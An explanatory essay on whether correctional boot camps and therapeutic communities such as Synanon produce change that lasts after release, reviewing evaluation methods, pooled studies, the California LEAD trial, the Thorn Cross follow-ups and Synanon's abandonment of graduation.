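# Whether intensive resocialization programs produce change that lasts outside the institution

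## What is a resocialization program, and how would we know that its effects last?

Resocialization is the deliberate replacement of a person's habits, norms and view of themselves with new ones, usually in a closed setting. Sociologists also use the word more loosely. EBSCO's reference article *Resocialization and Total Institutions* extends it to starting college or getting married, where people take up new behaviour informally and by choice, and distinguishes these cases from the formal, involuntary kind found mostly in institutions. Institutional programs include military basic training, political re-education camps, correctional boot camps and therapeutic communities. Correctional boot camps are short residential sentences, typically 90 to 180 days, modelled on basic training. Therapeutic communities are residential programs, mostly for people addicted to drugs, in which the community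 of residents, with its rules, jobs and group confrontation, is itself the treatment. Synanon was the first drug-free therapeutic community. All of these programs take people out of ordinary life for a time and then send most of them back to it, and the dispute is over how much of the change lasts after that.

The sociologist Erving Goffman (1961), in *Asylums*, called such places total institutions, where many people in the same situation live and work together under one authority, "cut off from the wider society for an appreciable period of time". In ordinary life, people sleep, work and play in different places, with different company and under different authorities. In a total institution, they do all three on one site, with a large group of others who are treated the same way, on a tight schedule that officials draw up to serve the institution's aims. Goffman's examples include prisons,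 mental hospitals, barracks, boarding schools and monasteries. Jones and Fowles (1984), in *Total institutions*, stress that this is an ideal type, a model for comparison that probably no real place fits exactly. A therapeutic community whose residents are free to leave, for example, is much less total than a prison camp.

Resocialization programs tend to combine isolation, a new role, constant feedback and some ceremony of completion. Boot camps clearly have all four. *Effects of Correctional Boot Camps on Offending* (Wilson, MacKenzie and Mitchell, 2005), the main review of research on the camps, describes an intake ceremony at which newcomers have their heads shaved and must immediately stand at attention. Inmates often arrive as squads or platoons. They wear uniforms, address officers by military titles and do push-ups on the spot when they misbehave, and those who finish often graduate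 in front of their families. These practices come from military basic training. In a therapeutic community, the new role is a position in a hierarchy of house jobs, and other residents give feedback in group sessions. In re-education camps, study and self-criticism serve a similar purpose, and a confession or an official finding of reform may take the place of a graduation.

### Change inside, transfer and fading

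People who argue about whether such programs "work" are often answering different questions. The first is whether people changed while they were inside. The second is whether the change transferred, meaning that it showed in their behaviour when someone first measured it in ordinary settings. The third is whether the change faded, meaning that it transferred but the difference from a comparison group shrank over time.

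Even change inside the institution is hard to establish, because inmates have reasons to look changed. Jones and Fowles give Goffman's list of the ways inmates cope. Some withdraw, some fight, some become "colonised", paying lip service while they wait to get out, and some convert, accepting the institution's view of them. The authorities accept only conversion, so a sensible inmate who has not converted will pretend to have done so. In *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1959), Goffman quotes the psychiatrist Harry Stack Sullivan on patients who had won release from a large mental hospital as "social recoveries". Sullivan thought many of them had simply learned to hide their symptoms from the people around them.

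An invented example shows how the patterns would look in follow-up data. Suppose a court randomly assigns 100 people to a program and 100 to an ordinary prison. In the last month before release, 80 people in the program group keep every rule, compared with 50 in the prison group, so conduct has at least changed inside the institution. Researchers then count how many people in each group are arrested at least once in each year after release.

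| Invented arrests per 100 people | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prison | 40 | 30 | 25 |
| Program, if nothing transfers | 40 | 30 | 25 |
| Program, if the change transfers and then fades | 25 | 26 | 25 |
| Program, if the change transfers and lasts | 25 | 18 | 15 |

Researchers who stop measuring after year one cannot tell whether a change will last. If they measure only in year three, they cannot tell whether a change faded or never carried over to life outside the institution. This distinction matters because fading suggests that something in life outside wore the change away, and support after release might prevent that. If the change never carried over, such support would have no gain to preserve.

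Published figures often hide the pattern because they are cumulative, meaning they count everyone who has reoffended at least once since release. If first-year arrests are 25 against 40, as above, and in the second year police arrest one in five of the people in each group who had not yet been arrested, the cumulative totals become 40 and 52. A gap of 12 points remains, even though the program made no difference in the second year.

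The length of follow-up matters for the same reason. The British government's *Exploratory Analysis of Proven Reoffending Rates by Follow-Up Period* tracks people in England and Wales who left custody, began a community sentence or received a caution in 2016/17. Within a year, 29.4 percent had committed an offence that led to a conviction or caution, and within seven years 53.2 percent had. The yearly increase fell from 9.1 percentage points in the second year to 1.6 in the seventh. A one-year study would identify more than half of those who reoffend within seven years. It would identify a smaller share in some groups, such as adults whose original offence was robbery, whose rate rose from 30.7 percent at one year to 72.6 percent at seven.

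### Why the comparison group matters

Many people stop offending or using drugs whether or not they go through a program. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics (BJS) found in *Recidivism of Prisoners Released in 24 States in 2008* (2021) that police arrested 43 percent of the released prisoners in the first year and 22 percent in the tenth. Part of that drop may be because some people were back in prison or had died. But a program that tracked only its own former inmates could see their arrest rate halve over a decade and wrongly credit itself with a decline that occurred among released prisoners generally. People also tend to join drug programs when their lives are at their worst, so some improvement is likely even without treatment.

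So the program's participants have to be compared with a group of similar people. Otherwise the comparison suffers from selection, which means that the outcomes differ because different people entered or finished the program, not because the program changed them. The English and Welsh figures contain an extreme case. Of adults who had served six months or less, 66.9 percent reoffended within a year, compared with 8.9 percent of those with sentences of more than ten years. These figures don't show that a decade in prison reforms people, because courts give short and long sentences to people with different offences and histories, and those who serve ten years are a good deal older when they come out.

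Random assignment prevents selection bias in who enters a program, but not in who finishes it. Many evaluations of resocialization programs introduce this second bias by counting only graduates. Suppose that 100 people enter a program and 60 finish it. Of the 60 graduates, 18 (30 percent) reoffend, and of the 40 dropouts, 28 (70 percent) do. In a comparison group of 100 similar people, 46 reoffend. The program did not reduce reoffending, because 46 of the 100 people who entered it also reoffended. The graduates' rate is lower only because the people who finished were already less likely to reoffend.

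The remedy is intention-to-treat analysis, which compares everyone assigned to the program with everyone assigned to the alternative, including dropouts. Wilson and colleagues explain that removing dropouts from the boot camp group alone makes the two groups less comparable, because the comparison group also contains people who would have dropped out of a boot camp, and nobody can identify them. Three of the four randomized boot camp evaluations in their review removed dropouts this way, although the practice made little difference across the boot camp studies as a whole.

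Intention-to-treat analysis measures the effect of assigning people to a program, including those who leave on the second day, so it may understate what a full stay does for someone who completes one. It also requires outcomes for everyone assigned, which evaluators often lack. Beaudry, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of psychological interventions in prison to reduce recidivism*, pooled 29 randomized trials with 9,443 participants and found reoffending data for only 6,528 of them. The largest, a Canadian trial of cognitive skills training, assigned 4,072 men and followed up 2,125. If the men lost from one arm differed from those lost from the other, random assignment no longer guarantees a fair comparison.

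Selection can return even after release. Some programs offer graduates aftercare, meaning treatment or supported housing that continues outside, and graduates choose whether to accept it. Beaudry and colleagues excluded the effect of one voluntary aftercare residence from their pooled analysis because counting it would have undone the randomization.

### Reading an odds ratio

Most reviews in this field report their results as odds ratios, which divide the odds of an outcome in one group by the odds in another. Suppose that 40 of 100 people from a program reoffend, compared with 50 of 100 in the comparison group. The odds of reoffending are 40 to 60, or 0.67, for the program group and 50 to 50, or 1, for the comparison group, so the odds ratio is 0.67. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference. Readers who treat an odds ratio as a comparison of percentages will overestimate the effect.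 In this example, the odds are a third lower in the program group, but the number of people who reoffend is only a fifth lower, at 40 instead of 50.

Either group can go on top of the fraction, and the outcome counted can be failure or success. Reversing the same example gives 1.5. Reviewers code the ratio in opposite directions. In the boot camp review by Wilson and colleagues, a ratio above 1 means that the camps' former inmates reoffended less, and the average of 1.02 amounts to no difference. In the prison treatment review by Beaudry and colleagues, a ratio below 1 favours the program, and the average across all trials was 0.72. A reader who applied the boot camp convention to the prison review would conclude that treatment made people worse. Dividing 1 by 0.72 converts the prison figure to the boot camp scale, giving about 1.39.

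An odds ratio of 0.72 means that if 50 of 100 untreated prisoners would reoffend, about 42 of 100 treated ones would. The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, ran from 0.56 to 0.92. But small trials with disappointing results often go unpublished, and when Beaudry and colleagues kept only trials that had treated at least 50 people, the average rose to 0.87, with an interval from 0.68 to 1.11. That interval includes 1, so the larger trials don't rule out that treatment had no effect.

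### What the outcome measures miss

Recidivism is a return to crime after release. Researchers don't observe it directly, so they count arrests, convictions or returns to prison, and the rate depends on which they count. *The Limits of Recidivism* (2022), a report by the US National Academies, gives figures for people who left prison in 34 states in 2012. Within five years, 70.8 percent had been arrested for a new crime, 54.4 percent had been convicted, and 45.8 percent had gone back to prison.

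Rearrest misses crimes that victims do not report or police do not solve, and it includes people who did nothing. It also depends on where people live, because someone on a heavily policed street is more likely to be arrested than someone who commits the same offence on a less policed one. Reconviction excludes many of the people wrongly arrested, but it also misses real offences for which a witness would not testify or a prosecutor dropped the charge. The recorded offence may also result from a plea bargain and be a poor guide to what the person did.

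Reincarceration is an even less direct measure of behaviour, because people on parole can go back to prison for a technical violation, such as a missed meeting or a failed drug test. A violation recorded as technical may also involve a new crime. In California in 2003–04, about 65 percent of more than 265,000 violations involved alleged breaches of the penal code, but the rest did not. Harding and colleagues, cited by the National Academies, found that imprisonment affected later reimprisonment but not later reconviction, and they traced the difference to technical violations.

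Reviewers disagree about which measure to trust. Wilson and colleagues prefer arrest, partly because a judge who knows that a defendant has been through a boot camp may sentence that defendant differently, which would distort any count of returns to custody. When a trial reported several measures, Beaudry and colleagues used the most serious, so they chose reconviction over rearrest. Both choices are defensible, but the two reviews' figures measure slightly different things.

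For drug programs, the outcome is relapse, a return to use after a period of abstinence, and researchers usually measure it by interviewing people about their drug use. Interviews can reveal behaviour that never reaches the police. But people forget, especially minor and repeated events, and those under supervision may fear that an honest answer will send them back. The people who are doing worst are often the hardest to find for an interview. Residents of therapeutic communities also spend months learning how a recovered person talks, so they may sound recovered even if they have relapsed. Urine tests are a useful check, but for most drugs they detect only use in the last few days.

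None of these measures shows whether a person's identity has changed, which is what resocialization programs set out to achieve. The National Academies consider it unreasonable to expect any single behavioural indicator to show whether someone has succeeded after prison. A man may turn forty, find steady work and go ten years without an arrest, and so count as a success, without having changed how he sees himself. Someone who has fully accepted the program's view of him may count as a failure after missing two appointments with a parole officer.

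## Do correctional boot camps change what people do after release?

Georgia and Oklahoma opened the first correctional boot camps in 1983, and Louisiana opened the first camp specifically for juveniles in 1985. By 1992, half the states and the Federal Bureau of Prisons were running a total of 41 programs, according to the National Institute of Justice (NIJ), the research agency of the US Department of Justice. *Correctional Boot Camps* (2003), a later NIJ review of ten years of research, lists 75 state camps for adults in 1995, as well as 30 camps for juveniles and 18 in county jails. By 2000, nearly a third of the state camps for adults had closed, leaving 51.

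For *The total effects of boot camps that house juveniles*, Meade and Steiner (2010) surveyed every state's juvenile justice department in the fall of 2009 and found that eleven states still ran camps for juveniles. They compared this with the 30 juvenile camps of 1995, but a state can run several camps, so the comparison doesn't show how much the number of camps fell. They could not tell whether states closed camps because evaluations kept finding no effect on crime or because of criticism, which included well-publicized cases of young people who were injured or died. The number of camps running today is uncertain. Open Oregon's textbook chapter *Boot Camps/Shock Incarceration* refers to the "few remaining boot camps", and Carter, in another textbook, cites a 2022 Pennsylvania corrections page for a camp called Quehanna.

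### The theory behind the camps

The camps left inmates almost no free time. Corrections Compendium's *Boot Camp Prisons Thrive*, an early survey of the programs, describes days that started at 5 a.m., or even 4, with drill, push-ups and obstacle courses under insistent drill instructors. Staff kept the inmates apart from other prisoners and allowed them few possessions, according to the reference article *Shock Incarceration and Boot-Camp Prisons*. Officers were verbally aggressive at first, to break down resistance before trying to build new habits.

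Supporters hoped that a short, harsh stay would shock people into respect and obedience, and that they would then obey the law after release. They also hoped inmates would learn self-control by practising it all day, under staff who watched closely enough to reward good behaviour and punish bad immediately. Boot camps appealed to politicians because they looked tough but usually held people for less than six months. Crime had risen in the 1960s and 1970s, the public had lost faith in rehabilitation and probation, and prisons were crowded.

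Critics expected the method to backfire. Cullen and colleagues, whom Meade and Steiner cite, argued that officers who humiliate inmates teach them aggression. Morash and Rucker objected that the camps ridicule empathy and compassion as weak and feminine, even though these qualities encourage people to obey the law.

The name "boot camp" soon covered very different programs. According to MacKenzie's *Results of a Multisite Study of Boot Camp Prisons*, the first camps focused on drill, physical training and hard labour, and later ones added counselling, schooling and drug treatment. In the early 1990s, inmates spent less than an hour a day on such rehabilitative activities in Georgia's camps and 5.6 hours in New York's, which the state organized as therapeutic communities.

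### What the studies found when pooled

Wilson, MacKenzie and Mitchell's review, introduced in the previous section, is the most thorough study of whether boot camps reduced crime. They looked for every study, published or not, that compared people from a boot camp with a group on probation or in ordinary custody. Their search ended in December 2003 and found 32 studies of 43 separate samples, nearly all American. Two-thirds of the studies were government reports, which agencies tend to release whatever the result, so the review is less likely than most to be missing studies with disappointing results.

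The average odds ratio was 1.02, where a figure above 1 favours the camps. If 50 of every 100 people in the comparison group reoffended, this ratio would mean that about 49.5 of every 100 boot camp participants did, or one fewer in every 200 people. The 95 percent confidence interval, from 0.90 to 1.14, corresponds to between about 47 and 53 participants in 100 reoffending. The camps may therefore have done a little good or a little harm on average, but a large effect in either direction is unlikely.

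The choice of measure made little difference. The average was 0.96 for arrests, 1.10 for convictions and 1.11 for returns to custody, and none differed significantly from 1.

Results varied between studies by more than chance would produce. Wilson and colleagues tried to find out why by averaging different groups of samples separately. The table converts some of their odds ratios into people per 100, again assuming that 50 of every 100 in the comparison group reoffend.

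| Samples | Number of samples | Odds ratio | Boot camp participants who reoffend, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43 | 1.02 | 49.5 |
| Randomized trials only | 4 | 0.92 | 52.1 |
| Camp compared with jail or prison | 17 | 1.15 | 46.5 |
| Camp compared with probation | 3 | 0.56 | 64.1 |
| Camp with a strong treatment focus | 24 | 1.10 | 47.6 |
| Camp with a weak treatment focus | 19 | 0.90 | 52.6 |
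| Adult camp with aftercare | 20 | 1.07 | 48.3 |
| Adult camp without aftercare | 6 | 0.99 | 50.3 |

Wilson and colleagues give little weight to the comparisons with prison and probation because some of the categories contain so few samples. At face value, the comparisons suggest that boot camps are slightly better than prison and much worse than probation. Selection could also explain the probation result, since judges tend to give probation to people who were less likely to reoffend anyway.

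### No early benefit to fade

An average near 1 could still conceal a temporary benefit if the camps kept people out of trouble for some months, until they went back to old friends and habits. Wilson and colleagues could have missed such a benefit because they generally used the longest follow-up in each study that still covered at least 90 percent of the original sample. They therefore repeated the analysis with the first results available after release, and the results were quite similar. On average, then, the change did not transfer outside the camps, even at the first measurement.

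This check can't rule out every short-lived effect. Where a study had only one follow-up, both analyses used the same figure, and a benefit that lasted a few weeks could have disappeared before anyone measured it. But most outcomes were cumulative, so a large gap in the first year would normally still show in later totals. The longest follow-ups show no gap on average.

### California's randomized trial

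The four randomized trials should be the best evidence in the review, but three of them left out people who had dropped out of the camp. This flaw is serious enough to undermine the random assignment, and it should make a camp look better than it is. Two also had severe attrition, meaning that the evaluators lost track of many participants, or of more in one group than in the other. The trials nevertheless averaged 0.92, slightly against the camps. Wilson and colleagues found this surprising and took it as further reason to think that the camps don't work. But with only four trials, the interval runs from 0.61 to 1.38, which is consistent with a considerable effect in either direction.

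The trial without these flaws took place in California. The California Youth Authority, which ran the state's institutions for young offenders, set up a program called LEAD, for leadership, esteem, ability and discipline. The agency's least serious offenders spent four months in a boot camp that emphasized treatment, then went on intensive parole. The whole program was planned to last ten months. Between September 1992 and August 1994, 348 eligible youths were randomly assigned to LEAD and 284 to a control group, who went to the agency's ordinary institutions.

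The California Youth Authority's *LEAD* (1997) reports no significant difference between the groups in criminal activity or the seriousness of their offences over the first 12 months. The LEAD parolees had more arrests, particularly for technical offences, and went back into detention more often. They didn't necessarily behave worse, since parole officers who see someone more often will also catch more violations.

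Bottcher and Ezell (2005), in *Examining the Effectiveness of Boot Camps*, later obtained the state's arrest records for the same youths and followed them for about seven and a half years. They found no significant difference between the groups in time to first arrest or average number of arrests. The trial's results are therefore consistent with those of the pooled studies for the first year. They also make a delayed benefit unlikely, such as one from lessons the youths absorbed only as they grew up.

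Bottcher and Ezell conclude that the combination of the camp and its "intensive aftercare program" failed. But Meade and Steiner, who count only treatment as aftercare, not supervision, record none for LEAD. The trial is therefore good evidence that close supervision did not make a boot camp effective, but much weaker evidence about whether continued treatment would have.

A larger but non-randomized study in the same state reached a similar result. Zhang (2001), in *An Evaluation of the Los Angeles County Juvenile Drug Treatment Boot Camp*, matched 427 graduates of a boot camp for young drug users with 427 graduates of the county's ordinary juvenile camps. Within five years, police had rearrested about 85 percent of each group. The one clear difference was that courts revoked probation for more of the boot camp graduates, which Zhang attributes to their closer supervision.

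### Thorn Cross and Colchester

The most encouraging long-term results come from England, where the prison service tried two kinds of camp for men aged 18 to 21. One, in a military establishment at Colchester, emphasized physical activity. The other was at the Thorn Cross young offender institution, where the men got up at 6 a.m. to clean their unit and drill, and finished at 10 p.m. after evening classes. During the day they had skills training, physical education and a course called Enhanced Thinking Skills, which used cognitive-behavioural methods to teach them to think before they acted. They could earn about an hour and a quarter of privileges a day. The program lasted 25 weeks and ended with a work placement outside the institution.

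Farrington, Ditchfield and colleagues (2002), in *Evaluation of Two Intensive Regimes for Young Offenders*, found that one year after release, significantly more of the Colchester men than of the Thorn Cross men had been reconvicted. The researchers attributed the lower reconviction rate at Thorn Cross to its thinking skills course, education, training, mentoring and support after release. But the men were not randomly assigned to the two camps, so the difference could partly reflect differences between the men sent to each. Comparing each camp's men with similar men from ordinary prisons is a fairer test, and Meade and Steiner report that it showed no significant difference for either camp in the share reconvicted after one year or two.

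Thorn Cross seems to have delayed and reduced offending, though it didn't end many criminal careers. Over two years, its former inmates went about two months longer than the control group before reoffending, and they committed fewer and less damaging offences. Their lower reconviction rate in the first year did not last into the second.

Accounts of the ten-year follow-up differ. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department service that rates programs, compares 176 Thorn Cross men with 127 controls and reports no significant difference in the share reconvicted within ten years. The Thorn Cross men averaged 15.6 reconvictions each and the controls 18.7. The reviewers call this difference significant but small, and rate the program "Ineffective". The program's evaluators, Jolliffe, Farrington and Howard (2013), report in *How long did it last?* that both the share reconvicted and the number of reconvictions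 were significantly lower among the Thorn Cross men, although the advantage shrank after about four years. The two accounts are compatible if the share reconvicted differed in the early years but no longer did by the tenth.

Jolliffe and colleagues estimate that the program had prevented 1.35 convictions per man after two years and 3.35 after ten. The yearly benefit therefore fell from about 0.68 convictions per man in the first two years to 0.25 in the next eight. Some of that decline would have happened anyway, because men commit fewer offences as they get older, which leaves fewer convictions to prevent. Still, the change seems to have carried over after release and then partly faded, which makes Thorn Cross an exception to the general pattern.

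It is harder to say how much of the advantage came from the program. The evaluators kept the men who dropped out in the analysis, which matters a great deal because little more than half of the 184 who started the program finished it. They also matched the groups on predicted risk of reconviction. But a selection team had interviewed the candidates and taken those it expected to respond well. The control group included men who had refused to go, men the team thought unmotivated and men with behaviour problems. A risk score calculated from criminal records would miss most of these differences. The evaluators also suspected that other institutions were hiding suitable candidates to avoid losing well-behaved inmates.

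The financial estimates are uncertain too. Farrington and colleagues estimated that after two years Thorn Cross had saved £5 for every £1 spent, while Colchester had lost money. Jolliffe and colleagues, counting convictions prevented, estimated that Thorn Cross had saved only £1.13 for every £1 spent after two years, and £3.93 after ten.

### What changed inside the camps

Most evaluations that measured change inside boot camps reported improvement, so the lack of an effect after release needs further explanation. Meade and Steiner collected 17 of these evaluations, covering camps that took at least some people under 18. Five of the seven studies of juvenile camps found several improvements, in areas such as self-esteem, depression and problem-solving. All ten studies of camps that mixed juveniles and adults found at least one improvement, though in two of them the only one was that inmates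 thought well of the camp and of what it had done for them.

Much of this evidence is weak. Nine of the 17 studies, including four of the seven juvenile studies, had no comparison group. In these nine, researchers questioned inmates during or at the end of their stay, or at both the beginning and the end, and attributed any favourable answers to the camp. A tenth study, in Texas, compared two groups of boot camp inmates, one of which had attended before the state expanded its drug treatment. The other seven studies compared a camp with some other kind of custody.

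Four of those seven come from a single project, which also shows why the comparison group matters. MacKenzie and Souryal (1993), in *Inmate Attitude Change During Incarceration*, gave questionnaires to boot camp inmates in seven states when they arrived and again near the end of their stay, usually about 90 days later. In five of the states, they also surveyed similar offenders in ordinary prisons. Twelve questions covered what inmates thought of the place they were in, with statements such as "I am becoming more mature here." Another 30 true-or-false questions measured antisocial attitudes, such as hostility to the police and other authorities, and scores on these had predicted reoffending in earlier research.

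Boot camp inmates in nearly every sample came to think better of their program, while prisoners' views of prison stayed the same or worsened. Both groups became less antisocial in their attitudes, and boot camp entrants improved significantly more than prisoners only in Florida. MacKenzie and Souryal suggested that the generally similar change in attitudes might be why people from boot camps and prisons reoffend at similar rates, though they warned against relying too much on attitudes alone. Someone addicted to drugs may leave with a better attitude to the police and still steal to pay for drugs.

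Meade and Steiner's summary table lists a significant fall in antisocial attitudes as an effect of the boot camps in Georgia, Louisiana, New York and South Carolina. It omits that antisocial attitudes also fell among prisoners outside the camps in those states, so anyone who reads only the table would think the camps had caused the change.

If a camp surveys only its graduates, their average attitude can look better simply because the most hostile inmates have left. In New York, people who later dropped out were already more antisocial than the others when they arrived, and they improved much less. The share of inmates who dropped out or were dismissed ranged from 2.8 percent in Georgia to 51.5 percent in Florida.

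Some of the change inside boot camps was probably real. The largest study in Meade and Steiner's collection compared 2,390 juveniles in 27 boot camps with 1,578 in other institutions. The boot camp youths felt safer from other residents and better prepared for release, though they saw more danger from staff. According to NIJ's 2003 review, their anxiety and depression also fell more than those of youths elsewhere. They became less impulsive and their social attitudes improved, while the other youths got worse on both measures. Because the comparison youths were also in institutions, confinement alone doesn't explain these differences. However, the findings depend on what young people told researchers while the institution still had power over them.

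Zhang's team interviewed 89 youths about their behaviour before and after the Los Angeles drug treatment camp. They reported less theft, violence, vandalism and drug selling after the camp, but no less drug use. The team also interviewed 100 other boot camp graduates and 100 graduates of ordinary camps a year after release. Offending had declined in both groups, so the improvement among the first 89 youths is not good evidence that the boot camp worked. The two groups also scored about the same on self-esteem, hopes for the future, sense of control over their lives and attitudes to authority, although the boot camp graduates were significantly more likely to say that they had enjoyed their time.

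Meade and Steiner found that reoffending after release did not differ between the camp and the comparison group in 14 of 23 evaluations of juvenile camps. Five evaluations reported less reoffending and four reported more. Two of the five favourable evaluations had no comparison group, so only three provide evidence that a camp did better than an alternative.

Meade and Steiner's table lists 24 evaluations of camps that took both juveniles and adults. Thirteen found no difference, eight found less reoffending and two found more. In the remaining evaluation, from Illinois, graduates returned to prison less often for new crimes but more often for technical violations. Meade and Steiner counted it twice for that reason, so their counts add up to 25. The results are more favourable than those for juvenile camps, but several of the favourable studies had poor comparison groups or did not report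 whether the difference was statistically significant.

Three of the 24 evaluations are from New York, where boot camp graduates returned to prison less often than the comparison group after one year and after two, but not after three. The benefit might have worn off. However, the three-year figures cover more than 20,000 graduates and the one- and two-year figures only about 3,000 each, so they describe different sets of people, and the later graduates might have differed from the earlier ones.

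Counting studies this way can also mislead because a small study may miss a real difference. Seven of the 14 juvenile evaluations that found no significant difference came from Florida counties and had between 28 and 64 youths in each group. In groups that small, a difference of ten percentage points would usually not be statistically significant. Pooling the results, as Wilson and colleagues did, largely avoids this problem. Their average for the 17 juvenile samples was 0.94, meaning boot camps did slightly worse than the alternatives.

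### Did camps with more treatment do better?

Defenders of the camps reply that it makes no sense to average programs that offered five hours of treatment a day with programs that offered hardly any. When Wilson and colleagues announced early results in 2001, Maryland corrections officials told Capital News Service that the findings did not surprise them (*Boot camps no better at stopping repeat crime than other means*, 2001). They insisted that their own camp worked because it included the social programming that researchers recommended.

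The pooled studies offer some support for this view. Camps with a strong treatment focus averaged 1.10, and those with a weak focus averaged 0.90. If 50 of every 100 people in the comparison group reoffend, this means about five fewer people per 100 reoffend after a camp with a strong focus than after one with a weak focus. The p-value was .11, so a gap at least this large would appear about one time in nine even if treatment focus made no difference. Researchers normally want less than one in twenty. Adult camps with a strong treatment focus had the highest average, 1.14, but even their interval, 0.95 to 1.38, includes the possibility of no effect.

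The results for counselling, drug treatment and aftercare are less consistent than one would expect from the theory. Juvenile camps without counselling did significantly worse than their alternatives, at 0.68, but there were only three of them, and the gap narrowed when the reviewers adjusted for differences in study design. Adult camps with drug treatment did slightly worse than those without it. Adult camps with aftercare averaged 1.07 and those without it 0.99, a difference well within chance. All 17 juvenile samples had some form of aftercare and still averaged 0.94, but there were no juvenile samples without it for comparison.

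Poor descriptions of the programs may be hiding a real effect of drug treatment. Wilson and colleagues had to count a camp as offering treatment if its report mentioned any. One camp might have run an intensive program modelled on a therapeutic community, while another only held Alcoholics Anonymous meetings. If treatment works only when it is intensive, grouping these camps together would make the benefit look smaller.

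*Multisite Evaluation of Shock Incarceration* (MacKenzie and Souryal, 1994) followed boot camp graduates from eight states after release. In five states, graduates reoffended no less than the comparison groups, and in the other three they did better on one measure. Meade and Steiner identify the three as Illinois, Louisiana and New York, and point out that inmates there spent the largest shares of their time on rehabilitation.

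Several details weaken this pattern. Oklahoma's camp offered three hours a day, the same as Illinois's, but made no difference. New York graduates did better only on technical violations, while Illinois graduates did better on new crimes but worse on technical violations. The three states also had longer programs and more intensive supervision after release, but so did some of the states where the camps made no difference. With so few states and so many differences between them, the evaluators could not tell which feature mattered, or whether any did.

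Supervision after release is a serious rival explanation for how boot camp graduates behave. A related report on the same research, the National Institute of Justice's *Shock Incarceration and Positive Adjustment During Community Supervision* (1993), examined work, housing, finances and similar signs of a settled life. Graduates adjusted no better or worse than other offenders. How intensively officers supervised people in the community did matter, whichever program they came from.

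The juvenile evaluations suggest a different role for treatment, which may have prevented the harm that critics feared from drill and humiliation without making the camps better than ordinary institutions. Of the 21 evaluations that had a comparison group, 15 covered camps with some treatment. Two of these found less reoffending, 12 found no difference, and one found more. The one that found more is Zhang's interview study, although Zhang concluded that the camp had no effect. Of the six evaluations that covered camps without treatment, one found less reoffending, two found no difference, and three found more. Six evaluations are too few to establish that treatment prevented harm. The poor result for camps without counselling in the pooled studies points the same way, but the reviews share many studies.

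A later evaluation partly supported Maryland's officials. According to Meade and Steiner, a 2007 study by MacKenzie, Bierie and Mitchell found that people from the state's adult camp reoffended slightly less than the control group. The camp used a cognitive-behavioural program of a kind that had worked elsewhere, but an independent assessment found that staff did not deliver it very well. A better-run version might have done more. But this result does not show that the military part of the camp helped, and an ordinary prison could offer the same treatment. Wilson and colleagues say they do not know whether treatment works better or worse in a boot camp than elsewhere. Meade and Steiner think it might work better, because staff can respond to good and bad behaviour immediately.

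### Saving prison beds

Even a camp that leaves reoffending unchanged may be worth having if it costs less, and defenders of the camps have better evidence on cost. LEAD youths initially spent 4.2 months less in custody than the control group did. The California Youth Authority estimated that this freed 126 beds a year and saved about $1.5 million. Similar estimates for juvenile camps are 148 beds a year in South Dakota and 17 in Oregon, where the camp was too small to save a meaningful amount of money. NIJ's 2003 review also reports that adult camps in Louisiana and New York reduced the need for prison beds.

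These savings depend on who goes to the camp. If a judge sends someone who would otherwise have received probation, the camp adds to the number of prisoners instead of reducing it. Savings are more likely when corrections officials choose from people already sentenced to prison who have enough time left to serve that finishing the camp would shorten it substantially. Many states instead admitted only nonviolent offenders with a first felony conviction, who would have served short terms anyway and had little reason to volunteer. Taxman, Smith and Rudes reviewed MacKenzie's research and concluded that the benefits of the camps, as states ran them, were unlikely to exceed the costs.

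The aims of saving beds and reducing crime also conflict. A longer stay leaves more time for treatment, but each extra month reduces the saving. GAO's *Prison Boot Camps* (1993), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, found that the camps cut costs because inmates got out earlier, not because a day in camp was cheaper. If California had released the same youths from its ordinary institutions 4.2 months early, it would have freed the same number of beds without any drill.

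## What happened to people who left Synanon?

Boot camps usually held people for a few months. Synanon, a community of former drug addicts in California, at first planned to keep members for about two years, and later told them to stay for life. Its founder, Charles Dederich, was a former salesman and an alcoholic who had stopped drinking with the help of Alcoholics Anonymous. Clark's *Therapeutic Communities and the Cultural Politics of Addiction Treatment, 1958-1974* (2014) describes how Dederich gathered a small group of recovering alcoholics and addicts in a run-down storefront in Venice Beach. The alcoholics resisted his plan to formalize the group, but the addicts backed him, and in 1958 Synanon became a non-profit corporation.

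Maillet (1972), a US Army officer, spent ten days at Synanon to find out whether it could help soldiers with drug and alcohol problems. By then it had about 1,800 members in eight settlements. Newcomers quit cold turkey, without medication, and then started work at the bottom, often mopping floors or washing dishes, for an allowance of about $1.50 a week. Those who behaved well and worked hard earned better jobs, nicer rooms and more privacy. They could see that former addicts ran the place. Members could leave for good at any time, but they could not come and go.

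At least twice a week, members sat in a circle of about twelve and played the Game. One player accused another of a fault such as laziness, bad workmanship or favouritism, and the rest joined in with questions, mockery and abuse. The accused had to defend themselves, even if they were crying, and if they failed, the others demanded to know how they would change. Players could say anything to anyone, including their bosses, as long as they did not use or threaten violence. Outside the Game, Synanon required courtesy. Serious offenders also got a "haircut", a fierce scolding from senior members, and sometimes had to choose between a shaved head and expulsion.

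Maillet thought that once the group condemned a habit, members eventually had to give it up, change the group's mind or leave. When Synanon banned tobacco, several hundred members left, but well over a thousand heavy smokers stayed and quit. Many told Maillet that tobacco had been harder to quit than heroin. Young members who had arrived only months earlier were surprised at how differently they now behaved. Maillet was impressed, but could not say whether the change would last without Synanon's support.

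### The end of graduation

Under the early plan, members first lived and worked inside Synanon, then took jobs outside while still living there, and finally moved out. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Synanon Church* describes a two-year program that could end with either a home and job outside or a position in Synanon, and most people who finished it took a position in Synanon.

Synanon stopped graduating addicts to life outside in 1968 or 1969, depending on the account. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project, Synanon decided in late 1968 and early 1969 to expect addicts to stay forever instead of preparing them to leave, and to let outsiders who had joined its Game clubs move in, even if they had never been addicts. The Los Angeles Times' *Life After Synanon* puts the end of graduation in 1969. Synanon probably dropped graduation in late 1968, and the new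 policy was in force during 1969.

In a 1971 interview quoted in *The Consumers Union Report on Licit and Illicit Drugs* (Brecher, 1972), Dederich called the idea of graduates "a sop to social workers and professionals". He considered addiction a fatal disease and said an addict would have to live at Synanon permanently: "I know damn well if they go out of Synanon they are dead." According to Brecher, Synanon had already conceded by the mid-1960s that, with few exceptions, its former members did not stay off drugs. Some who had seemed permanently cured relapsed promptly after leaving. If this is right, the change mostly failed to carry over to life outside Synanon, rather than fading there over time.

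Synanon also benefited financially from keeping people. Its business selling printed pens, key holders and other promotional gifts made more than a million dollars a year. The business paid its employees $50 a month, and most new members had to wait five years before they could apply for that pay.

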